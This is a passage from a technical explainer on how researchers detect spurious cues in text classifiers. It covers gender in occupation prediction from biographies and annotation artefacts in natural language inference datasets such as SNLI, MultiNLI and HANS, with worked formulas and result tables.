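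The paper describes these percentages as shares of the errors that the swap corrected in each occupation, but such shares should add up to 100%, and these are too small to do so. They make more sense as shares of all the people of that gender in the occupation. *Balancing the Scales* (2024) counts 136 female rappers in the collection, so about 34 would be in the test set, and 5 out of 34 is 14.7%.

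Deleting names and gendered words before training narrowed the gaps and left accuracy roughly the same. But the correlation with the share of women fell only to 0.74, and a classifier could still predict a person's gender from the remaining words 65.5% of the time on a balanced sample. A neural network reached 68.2%, and its most heavily weighted words included "women", "husband" and "mother". *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) reports that RoBERTa, a newer model, predicted gender correctly from such texts more than 90% of the time.

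### Fact and foil

The gap in recall shows that gender affects the surgeon class, but not which other class it leads the model to mistake surgeons for. An ordinary attribution for the surgeon score doesn't show that either. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a dentist who works at a medical centre and specialises in oral and maxillofacial surgery. "Medical" would rank high in an ordinary explanation because it is good evidence for dentist, but it is equally good evidence for surgeon. "Oral" is more useful for telling those two apart, although "medical" would be enough to tell a dentist from an accountant.

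In a contrastive explanation, the outcome to be explained is called the fact and the alternative is called the foil. For example, an applicant's degree may explain why a company hired that person rather than nobody, but not why it preferred that person to another applicant with the same degree. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws on research into how people explain things to each other to argue that highlighted words mean little to a reader without such a contrast. When an explanation names no foil, readers tend to supply one, and it may be the wrong one.

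### Subtracting one class from the other

For the parcel message in the online shop, the contrastive column came from subtracting one attribution from another. Jacovi and colleagues subtract the classes themselves, which is possible because the last step of most neural classifiers is linear. The network turns the text into a vector *h*, and each class *k* has a weight vector *w<sub>k</sub>*. The raw score of the class is *w<sub>k</sub>* · *h*, so the margin between fact and foil is

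$$z_{\text{fact}} - z_{\text{foil}} = (w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}})\cdot h = u \cdot h$$

The model prefers the fact whenever *u* · *h* is positive. Any part of *h* at right angles to *u* adds the same amount to both scores and has no influence on the choice between them. Projecting *h* onto *u* discards that part:

$$C(h) = \frac{u\,u^{\mathsf T}}{u^{\mathsf T}u}\,h$$

The next step is to remove something from the input or from *h* and see what changes. To remove a word, they replace it with a mask, a placeholder that RoBERTa often met in its original training. If *p* stands for the model's probabilities before the removal and *q* for those after it, the contrastive effect is

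$$\delta = \frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}}+p_{\text{foil}}} - \frac{q_{\text{fact}}}{q_{\text{fact}}+q_{\text{foil}}}$$

The first fraction is the probability of the fact when the fact and the foil are the only classes considered. A positive *δ* means that whatever was removed had favoured the fact over the foil.

Softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, so this fraction depends only on the margin:

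$$\frac{p_{\text{fact}}}{p_{\text{fact}}+p_{\text{foil}}} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-u\cdot h)}$$

The projection does not change *u* · *h*, so it does not affect *δ*. A developer who only wants to know how a word affects the choice between two classes can skip the projection and compute *δ* from the output probabilities of any softmax classifier.

### Dentist, surgeon, accountant

An invented classifier represents each text as a vector *h* of two numbers. The first measures how medical the text is and the second how much it is about teeth. The weights are (2, 2) for dentist, (2, 0) for surgeon and (−2, 0) for accountant. The dentist's biography has *h* = (1.5, 0.5). Suppose that removing "medical" lowers the first number by 1 and removing "oral" lowers the second by 1.

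| Removed word | *h* | Dentist score | Surgeon score | Accountant score | *δ*, foil surgeon | *δ*, foil accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1.5, 0.5) | 4 | 3 | −3 | – | – |
| medical | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| oral | (1.5, −0.5) | 2 | 3 | −3 | 0.46 | 0.01 |

Removing either word lowers the dentist score by 2, so an ordinary attribution for that score would rank them equally. With surgeon as the foil, "medical" has no effect and only "oral" favours dentist over surgeon. Projection gives the same result. The difference between the dentist and surgeon weights is (0, 2), and projecting *h* onto it gives (0, 0.5), which removes the medical component. For dentist against accountant, the difference is (4, 2) and the projection is (1.4, 0.7), which keeps both components.

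### Removing gender from the representation

Masking works for a word, but gender isn't confined to a few words. To remove it from *h*, Jacovi and colleagues used a method called iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had introduced. First, train a linear classifier to predict gender from *h*. It will have some weight vector *v*. Then delete the component of every *h* that lies along *v*:

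$$h' = \left(I - \frac{v\,v^{\mathsf T}}{v^{\mathsf T}v}\right)h$$

Now *v* · *h′* is zero for every text, so this classifier can no longer distinguish gender. A new one trained on the projected vectors can usually still predict gender from another direction, so the procedure repeats until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds of projection on a BIOS classifier built on BERT. In each round they trained the gender classifier on a single, randomly chosen occupation, because gender can be detectable within one occupation, such as nursing, even when it is undetectable across the whole collection. After the projections they retrained the occupation classifier's last layer. The typical gap in recall between men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Some of the removed directions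 must have helped to identify occupations. For example, if female attorneys in the data practised family law more often than male attorneys, a direction that predicted gender would also carry information about family law.

Later work suggests that so many rounds may be unnecessary. In experiments on gender in word vectors, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds with a single well-chosen projection. The single projection was about as effective at preventing linear classifiers from detecting gender, and it changed the rest of the vector space less.

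Linear projection can miss gender completely if the network stores it in a nonlinear combination of numbers. For example, if men's biographies lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and women's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), no straight line separates the two groups, so a linear classifier finds no direction for the projection to remove. Gender is still easy to recover, because the two numbers have the same sign for men and opposite signs for women. Something similar happened when Ravfogel and colleagues applied their method to word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

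This matters less for the contrastive method, because the last layer is linear and cannot use a non-linear trace. Earlier layers can use one, and may already have turned "she" into evidence for nurse before the projection, so a *δ* of zero shows only that the last layer did not use gender.

### Paralegal rather than attorney

Jacovi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the 27 occupations and reached 87.5% accuracy. They then removed gender and computed *δ* for every pair of classes. These are the five largest effects, with the share of men calculated from the counts in *Balancing the Scales*.

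| Fact | Men | Foil | Men | *δ* when gender is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | 15% | Attorney | 62% | 0.804 |
| Professor | 55% | Teacher | 40% | 0.225 |
| Accountant | 63% | Psychologist | 38% | 0.108 |
| Nurse | 9% | Physician | 49% | 0.084 |
| Teacher | 40% | Poet | 51% | 0.072 |

The first effect is very large. The probability of paralegal against attorney was at most 1 before gender was removed, so it must have averaged less than 0.2 afterwards. Without gender, the model would have classified most of these people as attorneys. As expected, maleness counted towards attorney.

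Unequal numbers of men and women do not explain the size of the effect. Nurses and physicians differ in their share of men almost as much as paralegals and attorneys do, but the effect for them is about a tenth as large. The collection has only 1,767 paralegals and nearly 19,000 nurses, so the model may have had too few paralegals to learn what else distinguishes them.

There is also reason to doubt that all of the 0.804 is due to gender. In a second experiment, Jacovi and colleagues masked names and pronouns instead, and *δ* for paralegal against attorney was only 0.105. Part of the difference must come from words like "husband", which the masks left in place. But the projection may also have removed legitimate evidence that correlates with gender. Removing an equal number of random directions would have helped to show how much of the effect comes from general damage to the representation,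 but they report no such control.

The masking experiment gives more detail about each class. Attorney was by far the most important foil for paralegals. Names and pronouns helped separate nurses mainly from physicians (0.035) and interior designers mainly from architects (0.041). They had almost no effect on separating paralegals from composers (0.0002).

The top foil for rappers was DJ, at 0.019. Gender can hardly explain this, because about nine in ten people in both classes are men. Stage names seem a more likely cue, and a developer could test this by masking names and pronouns separately.

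### Why close classes are more exposed

A spurious cue has the most influence where the genuine evidence is weak. Suppose that being a woman adds 1 to the margin of paralegal over both attorney and DJ, and being a man subtracts 1. Genuine evidence adds only 0.5 against attorney, since paralegals and attorneys both work with clients, courts and documents, but it adds 6 against DJ. A male paralegal then has a margin of −0.5 over attorney and is misclassified, while his margin over DJ is still 5. Training makes this difference larger, because learning a shortcut improves a model more when the genuine evidence leaves many examples undecided.

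The measure itself exaggerates this pattern. For a female paralegal, removing the cue lowers the margin over both attorney and DJ by 1, but *δ* is 0.20 for attorney and 0.002 for DJ, because probabilities barely change when they are already close to 1. A ranking by *δ* will therefore always place close pairs higher, even if the cue has the same weight everywhere. Reporting the change in the raw margin as well would avoid this confusion.

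Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, with an experiment that counted errors. They paired mostly male occupations with mostly female ones and trained a classifier on each pair. Gender matched the occupation's majority for 99% of the people in one half of the training data and 80% in the other. It never matched in the test data, so every nurse was a man and every physician was a woman.

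| Pair | Similarity | Accuracy with gender reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney, paralegal | close | 8.4% |
| Professor, psychologist | close | 22.5% |
| Physician, nurse | close | 35.0% |
| Rapper, psychologist | distant | 39.8% |
| DJ, paralegal | distant | 74.9% |
| Rapper, paralegal | distant | 77.3% |

The five closest pairs they tested averaged 28.3%, and the five most distant averaged 58.4%. Paralegal appears in the worst pair and in the two best, so the weakness comes from the pairing rather than the class itself. Similarity doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because rapper against psychologist, a distant pair, did slightly worse than chiropractor against nurse, a close pair that scored 41.9%.

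The absolute figures are lower than a normal classifier's would be because Grunenwald and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels, to make gender competitive with the professional vocabulary, and trained only a linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They also tried invariant risk minimisation, a training method that penalises a model for using a relation whose strength differs between the two halves of the training data. This raised the average for close pairs to 72.3%, but the classifier, now less able to rely on gender, reached only 47.1% on attorney against paralegal, about the same as guessing.

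### The wrong prediction as fact

To explain an error, Jacovi and colleagues make the wrong prediction the fact and the true class the foil. They mask each word and each pair of adjacent words, and rank them by how much the masking changes the contrast between fact and foil. In one example, the model predicted physician for a text about a medical student whose patient dies, but the recorded label is surgeon. Without a foil, the most important phrase was "top medicine", which is no reason to prefer physician, since surgeons study medicine too. With surgeon as the foil, the most important phrase was "patients died".

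The second phrase answers the right question, but it may not reveal the cause of the error. The text reads like the plot of a film, and nothing in it suggests surgery. The paper's other two example errors are similar. One is a news report about evidence of abuse, labelled physician, and the other is the career of a Maltese transport manager, labelled accountant. The model predicted attorney for both. In all three cases, the classifier never saw the sentence that justified the label. A contrastive explanation shows which phrases the model relied on, but someone has to read the text to notice that the evidence is missing.

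Each explanation also covers only one foil, and 27 classes make 702 ordered pairs. For a single error, the true class is the natural foil, but a class that loses texts to many others needs more than one contrast. Jacovi and colleagues measured how much a contrast leaves out by keeping only *C*(*h*) and checking how far all the model's probabilities moved. For attorney predictions, they moved by 0.53 with only the contrast to DJ and by 2.20 with only the contrast to paralegal (the unit is a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities). The contrast to DJ leaves out less because it also separates attorneys from most other people, while the contrast to paralegal is narrower.

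Masking a word requires rerunning the whole network, but the projections act only on the last layer. So they can measure how much that layer relies on gender, but not where in the network the gender information came from or which parts of the text carried it.

### Features inside the network

To look further inside, researchers need units they can interpret. Single neurons are a poor choice because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first (the numbers in one of its layers) as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active for any given word:

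$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here *x* is the activation vector, *v<sub>i</sub>* the direction of feature *i*, *f<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) its strength and *b* a constant. The error *ε*(*x*) is the part of *x* that the features do not reproduce. Training rewards a small error and few active features, which tends to produce features that a person can describe.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied this to a classifier that used Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell nurses from professors. They trained it only on biographies of female nurses and male professors, so gender predicted the label perfectly. With a variant of integrated gradients, they estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's output, and found 67 features that mattered. They read the texts that activated each one most strongly and judged 55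 to be irrelevant to the occupation. Many of these promoted language associated with women. They then set all 55 to zero.

| Classifier | Accuracy on occupation | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

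The test set had equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors, and the worst group is the one of these four with the lowest accuracy. After retraining, the repaired classifier did nearly as well as one trained on balanced data. The repair needed no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, whereas linear projection requires a gender label for every training text. However, Marks and colleagues planted the gender cue themselves, so it is unclear whether someone who did not suspect gender would have rejected the same 55 features. Nurses and professors are also fairly easy to tell apart, and fewer useful features might remain for a more similar pair, such as paralegals and attorneys.

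Researchers have also tested FIND, the method that switches off learned features, on biographies. Jourdan and colleagues used all 28 occupations but only the last layer. They split its representation into 20 components and measured how much varying each one changed the predicted gender and the predicted occupation. They then removed the components that mattered most for gender relative to occupation. Because they ranked the components across all occupations together, the ranking can't show that a component matters for paralegals but not for dentists.

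More recent studies use biographies mainly to compare methods. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), autoencoders specialised in rare concepts raised accuracy on the worst group by 12.5% over general-purpose ones. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines several autoencoders and scores the result by how well removing gender features repairs classifiers for pairs such as professor and nurse. It selects those features automatically, using a classifier trained to predict gender, so someone must already suspect that gender is the problem. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) trains a sparse linear classifier on the features to find the important ones, and a person then picks out those related to gender.

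These experiments judge a repair by overall or worst-group accuracy, which shows little about individual occupations. A developer could get closer to a class-by-class diagnosis by taking only the biographies that the model confuses between two classes, such as paralegal and attorney, and ranking the features by their effect on the margin between those classes.

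## Sentence pairs: traces of the annotators' habits

A word like "oral" in a biography can be good evidence for one occupation, but single words should be much weaker evidence in natural language inference. There, the classifier receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the relation between them. The label is entailment if the premise guarantees the hypothesis, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutral if it leaves the question open. The hypothesis "The dog is asleep" follows from the premise "The dog is napping" but contradicts the premise "The dog is chasing a ball", so its label depends on the premise.

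Most research on the task uses two collections: SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, and MultiNLI, which covers ten genres. Crowd workers read each premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. The classes are therefore almost the same size, so a shortage of examples can't explain why a model does badly on one of them.

Writing three sentences for every premise encourages shortcuts. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is that at least three people are there, the neutral one is that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction is that she is not taking money for them. Workers made a detail vaguer, added a reason, or added a "not" in this way thousands of times.

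### Guessing the label without the premise

To measure how much these habits reveal about the correct label, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent class. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reported that models given only the hypothesis clearly beat this baseline on six of ten inference datasets.

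Gururangan and colleagues found the telltale words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word *w* and a class *k* occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(w,k) = \log\frac{p(w,k)}{p(w)\,p(k)} = \log\frac{p(k \mid w)}{p(k)}$$

PMI overrates rare words, so they first added 100 to every count. Suppose one word occurs three times, always in contradictions, and another occurs 1,200 times, 900 of them in contradictions. The raw scores are 1.10 and 0.81, which puts the rare word first. After the adjustment, the scores are 0.02 and 0.69.

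| Class | Some strongly associated words | Likely habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, various | replacing a specific word or number with a general one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, popular, favorite, because | adding a detail or a reason |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing, sleeping, cat | denying the premise, or describing something incompatible |

"Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" is an easy way to contradict the many captions about dogs. Workers may have picked up some of these habits from SNLI's guidelines, which paired a premise about two dogs running through a field with an entailed hypothesis about "animals outdoors".

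Hypothesis length is also a cue to the label. Half of SNLI's hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Workers seem to have made many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other pairs.

A table of per-class scores would barely reveal these artefacts, because they inflated the scores for all three classes. When Jacovi and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on MultiNLI hypotheses alone, it correctly classified 52.3% of the development pairs, which were divided almost equally among the classes.

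Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into an easy part, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI's first test set, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. They conclude that the models relied heavily on artefacts. Some of the gap probably comes from mislabelled and ambiguous pairs, which would end up in the hard part and be difficult for any model.

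### Pairs that share all their words

Word lists cannot reveal a cue that lies in the relation between the two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models label a pair as entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. This rule is usually correct in MultiNLI's training data, where 2,158 such pairs are entailed and 261 are not. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can learn a second shortcut based on negation and keep the first.

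To test this, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs generated from templates. All of them have complete word overlap, and half are entailed. The overlap takes three forms. The hypothesis may reuse scattered words of the premise, repeat an unbroken run of them, or repeat a whole clause. HANS treats neutral and contradiction as one class, "not entailed". McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on both sets:

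| Model | MultiNLI | Scattered: entailed | Scattered: not entailed | Run: entailed | Run: not entailed | Clause: entailed | Clause: not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| ESIM (reads in sequence) | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| SPINN (uses a parse tree) | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
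| BERT | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

On HANS, BERT's recall is 0.97 for entailed pairs and 0.12 for the others, which gives F1 scores of 0.68 and 0.21. Its overall accuracy of 0.55 is close to what random guessing would achieve, but guessing would give a recall of about 0.5 for both classes.

People find the pairs that are not entailed no harder than the entailed ones. Crowd workers labeled 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the others correctly, and three linguists averaged 97% overall. Bad labels therefore probably don't explain the models' scores.

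### One hundred copies of BERT

The BERT figures above come from a single trained model. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the final layer. Accuracy on MultiNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs where the sentences share scattered words but the first does not entail the second, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The table breaks this group down by sentence pattern and includes the 2019 model for comparison.

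| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | 2019 BERT | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
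| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The 2019 model scored zero on both the first and the last pattern. Nearly every copy fails on passives, so that weakness is a stable result of training BERT on MultiNLI. But the failure on swapped subjects and objects depends heavily on chance, and retraining the model might remove much of it. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that do well on this part of HANS and those that fail settle in separate regions of low training error, so they are better described as two kinds of solution than as points on a continuous scale.

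The copies also help find doubtful labels. All 100 models misclassified the same 526 of the 9,815 MultiNLI development pairs. In one of these, the premise is that 58 percent of a company's beds lie empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". The recorded label is entailment, although the premise mentions no report. Other pairs have sound labels but require counting or world knowledge, so a pair that every model gets wrong is worth rereading but not necessarily mislabeled.

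### How a good average hid the failure

MultiNLI contains very few pairs that could have exposed the overlap rule. If the development set has the same proportions as the training set, about 60 of its pairs have complete overlap, and only six or seven of those are not entailed. A model that got all six or seven wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A confusion matrix would look normal too, because the errors would be spread over two classes with more than 3,000 pairs each.

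Even scoring the overlapping pairs separately would have missed most of the problem. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares HANS with the MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise.

| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MultiNLI overlap pairs, entailed | MultiNLI overlap pairs, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
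| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as sentences beginning with "probably". A low HANS score therefore reflects both reliance on word overlap and unfamiliar grammar. MultiNLI scores, by contrast, make models look better than they are, since many of the pairs contain a negation or some other cue that leads a model to the right label.

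More varied training data removes most of the failure. When the HANS team added 30,000 pairs built on the same patterns, about 8% of the original training set, BERT's accuracy rounded to 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MultiNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could evidently learn the distinction when the training data required it, but it could also learn a new shortcut. When the team left the entailed passives out of the added pairs but kept those that are not entailed, BERT got every entailed passive wrong, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never entails anything.

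### Which class each cue counts against

The claim that overlap suggests entailment doesn't specify whether overlap counts against neutral, contradiction or both. Jacovi and colleagues applied their contrastive method to a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI. The method measures how much the probability of one class relative to another changes when a cue is removed. For overlap, they used the same kind of projection as for gender in the biographies. The projection gave no clear result for negation, so two of them took 90 hypotheses that the model had labelled entailment and 90 it had labelled neutral, and rewrote each by hand to include a negation without changing its meaning.

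| Cue | Counts towards | Against | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | entailment | neutral | 0.433 |
| Word overlap | entailment | contradiction | 0.006 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | entailment | 0.195 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | neutral | 0.051 |

The overlap result fits the data. Among MultiNLI pairs whose hypothesis takes all its content words from the premise, 63.7% are entailed, 29.6% are contradictions and only 6.7% are neutral. Workers had to add something new to write a neutral sentence, but they could write a contradiction just by adding "not". But the figure of 0.006 may understate the effect of overlap in separating entailment from contradiction, because this measure hardly changes when the model is already sure, and entailment is probably easier to tell from contradiction than from neutral.

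Together the two cues may explain the HANS scores. Overlap counts against neutral, and a hypothesis without a negation lacks the usual sign of contradiction, which leaves entailment. This is a guess, because Jacovi and colleagues did not run their method on HANS, but a developer could check it by computing both contrasts for the pairs the model gets wrong.

Word counts would have put the effects of negation in the wrong order. Of the MultiNLI hypotheses with a negation, 61.0% are contradictions, 21.4% are entailed and 17.6% are neutral. Based on these figures, negation should count against neutral slightly more than against entailment, but in the model its effect against entailment is nearly four times as large. The rewriting may be partly responsible, because a sentence like "He is not awake" is harder to match with "He is asleep". Rewording the same hypotheses without adding a negation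 would show how much of the 0.195 effect comes from the rewording.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

Word attributions don't show an overlap cue well, because highlighting words doesn't show that they match the words of another sentence. Another approach is to find which training examples led the model to its prediction. The direct method is to delete each example in turn, retrain the model and compare the predictions. This takes too much computation when there are thousands of examples, but influence functions can estimate the result without retraining. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

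Training chooses the parameters *θ* that minimise the average loss (the measure of error) over *n* examples. Suppose that example *i* gets a little extra weight *ε*:

$$\hat\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} L_j(\theta) + \varepsilon L_i(\theta)$$

At the minimum the gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition shows how the parameters move as *ε* grows from zero:

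$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L_i(\hat\theta), \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla^2 L_j(\hat\theta)$$

*H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. By the chain rule, the effect on the loss for a test input gives the influence score

$$s_i = -\frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{d\varepsilon} = \nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\mathsf T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i$$

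To explain a prediction, one computes *L*<sub>test</sub> for the label the model chose, even if that label is wrong. A positive score then means the training example supported the prediction.

In a model with one parameter, *H* = 2 and a test gradient of −0.5, a training example with a gradient of −0.8 has a score of (−0.5)(−0.8)/2 = 0.2. The score is positive because raising the parameter lowers both losses. An example with a gradient of 0.4 scores −0.1. Deleting an example means setting *ε* to −1/*n*, so deleting the first example from a set of 10,000 would raise the test loss by about 0.00002.

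For a real network, *H* has a row and a column for every parameter, far too many to store or invert. Koh and Liang's method needs only products of *H* with a vector, which a program can compute without writing *H* down. Starting from the test gradient *g*, it repeats the step

$$v_{t+1} = g + (I - H)\,v_t$$

If *v* stops changing, then *Hv* = *g*, so *v* is the required *H*<sup>−1</sup>*g*. In practice, each step estimates *H* from a few training examples, and the program rescales the loss so that the steps converge. The theory assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks. Damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of *H*, makes the calculation possible but not exact.

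### Influential examples with overlapping words

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*) tried this on BERT. They trained only its last four layers and the output layer on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs, with the neutral and contradiction labels merged. Scoring all 10,000 pairs for one test input took about ten minutes on one GPU. At that rate, scoring the full training set of 393,000 pairs would take about six and a half hours per prediction.

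They first checked the scores by retraining. Removing the 10% of training pairs with the highest positive scores lowered the model's confidence in its predictions by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% changed it by only 0.1%. The approximation therefore finds large groups of pairs that matter, but this test doesn't show that it ranks individual pairs correctly.

One of their HANS examples has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". BERT correctly predicted entailment, but none of the most supportive training pairs they list has a passive premise. One pairs "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". The premise and hypothesis in these pairs have overlapping words, which suggests that BERT got the right answer for the wrong reason.

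To measure this, Han and colleagues fitted a curve to the overlap rate of each training pair as a function of its standardised influence:

$$\text{overlap}_i \approx a + b\,s_i + c\,s_i^2$$

A large positive *c* means that the most influential pairs, whether they support or oppose the prediction, have unusually high overlap. The same analysis was done for negation.

| Test pairs | *c* for overlap (× 1,000) | *c* for negation (× 1,000) |
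|---|---|---|
| HANS, predicted entailment | 3.28 | – |
| HANS, predicted not entailed | 3.30 | – |
| 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 0.65 | – |
| HANS, truly entailed | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with "not" added to the hypothesis | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Overlap matters as much when the model rejects entailment as when it predicts entailment, so the cue still affects the predictions that the model gets right on HANS. Adding "not" brings in examples with negation and makes overlap much less important, which suggests that the two cues compete.

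A simpler explanation of the same numbers is that a test pair is influenced mostly by training pairs that resemble it. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so *c* could be high even if overlap played no part in the decision. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding an artefact in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model used it.

They also compared influence with a gradient-based word attribution. For film reviews the two methods agreed, since training reviews containing the test review's most important word had higher influence. For inference the pattern was reversed. This is a reason to distrust word highlights on sentence pairs, or at least to check them another way.

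### Highlighting words in the training examples

A list of influential training pairs doesn't show what the pairs have in common. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) therefore applies word attribution to the training examples. One version takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to each word of the training text to show which words made the example influential.

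They tested this on HANS pairs that BERT had wrongly labelled as entailment. A method succeeded if the top word in the retrieved training pair occurred in both its premise and its hypothesis. A random choice succeeds 16.7% of the time. Methods based on influence reached 38% to 40%, and methods that retrieved the training pairs with the most similar internal representations reached 72% to 81%. The higher figures are less impressive than they look because pairs similar to a HANS pair probably have high word overlap themselves. If a training hypothesis takes every word from its premise, any word the method highlights in that hypothesis counts as a success.

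A small user study gives better evidence that the combination helps. Pezeshkpour and colleagues inserted artefacts into film reviews, such as particular first names in positive reviews, and asked nine graduate students to identify the artefacts from explanations of a model's errors. The students found 3.7% of them with influential examples alone, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 47.0% with the combined method. Most of those who saw only whole training reviews gave up early.

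The method requires test texts on which the artefact causes errors. HANS provided them here because McCoy and colleagues already suspected that models were using the overlap rule. For an unknown fault, a developer would have to start from whatever errors the classifier makes on the weak class.

### Is every correlated word an artefact?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a test of language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Even "amazing" can appear in a negative review, and someone who understands the language would not decide by that word alone. For SNLI's three classes, this means that each label should follow each word a third of the time. They test this with

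$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}, \qquad p_0 = \frac{1}{3}$$

where *p̂* is the share of the word's *n* occurrences that have the label. To allow for testing 28,000 words, *z* must exceed about 5. A word whose share is 36% has a *z* of 0.6 if it occurs 100 times and 17.9 if it occurs 100,000 times. PMI would rank both near the bottom, since 36% is so close to a third.

The test flags many words, including "for" and "to" as signs of the neutral class. To check whether models use these words, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. High-*z* words raised the probability of their associated class by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with low-*z* words. One-word inputs are unlike anything in the data, so the effect in whole sentences could be quite different.

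More data from the same workers would make the imbalance easier to detect but would not remove it. Suppose that, in a balanced two-class problem, the workers reject a share *r* of the examples in which a word goes against their habit. As the dataset grows, the share of the word's examples that have the habitual label approaches 1/(2 − *r*) instead of one half.

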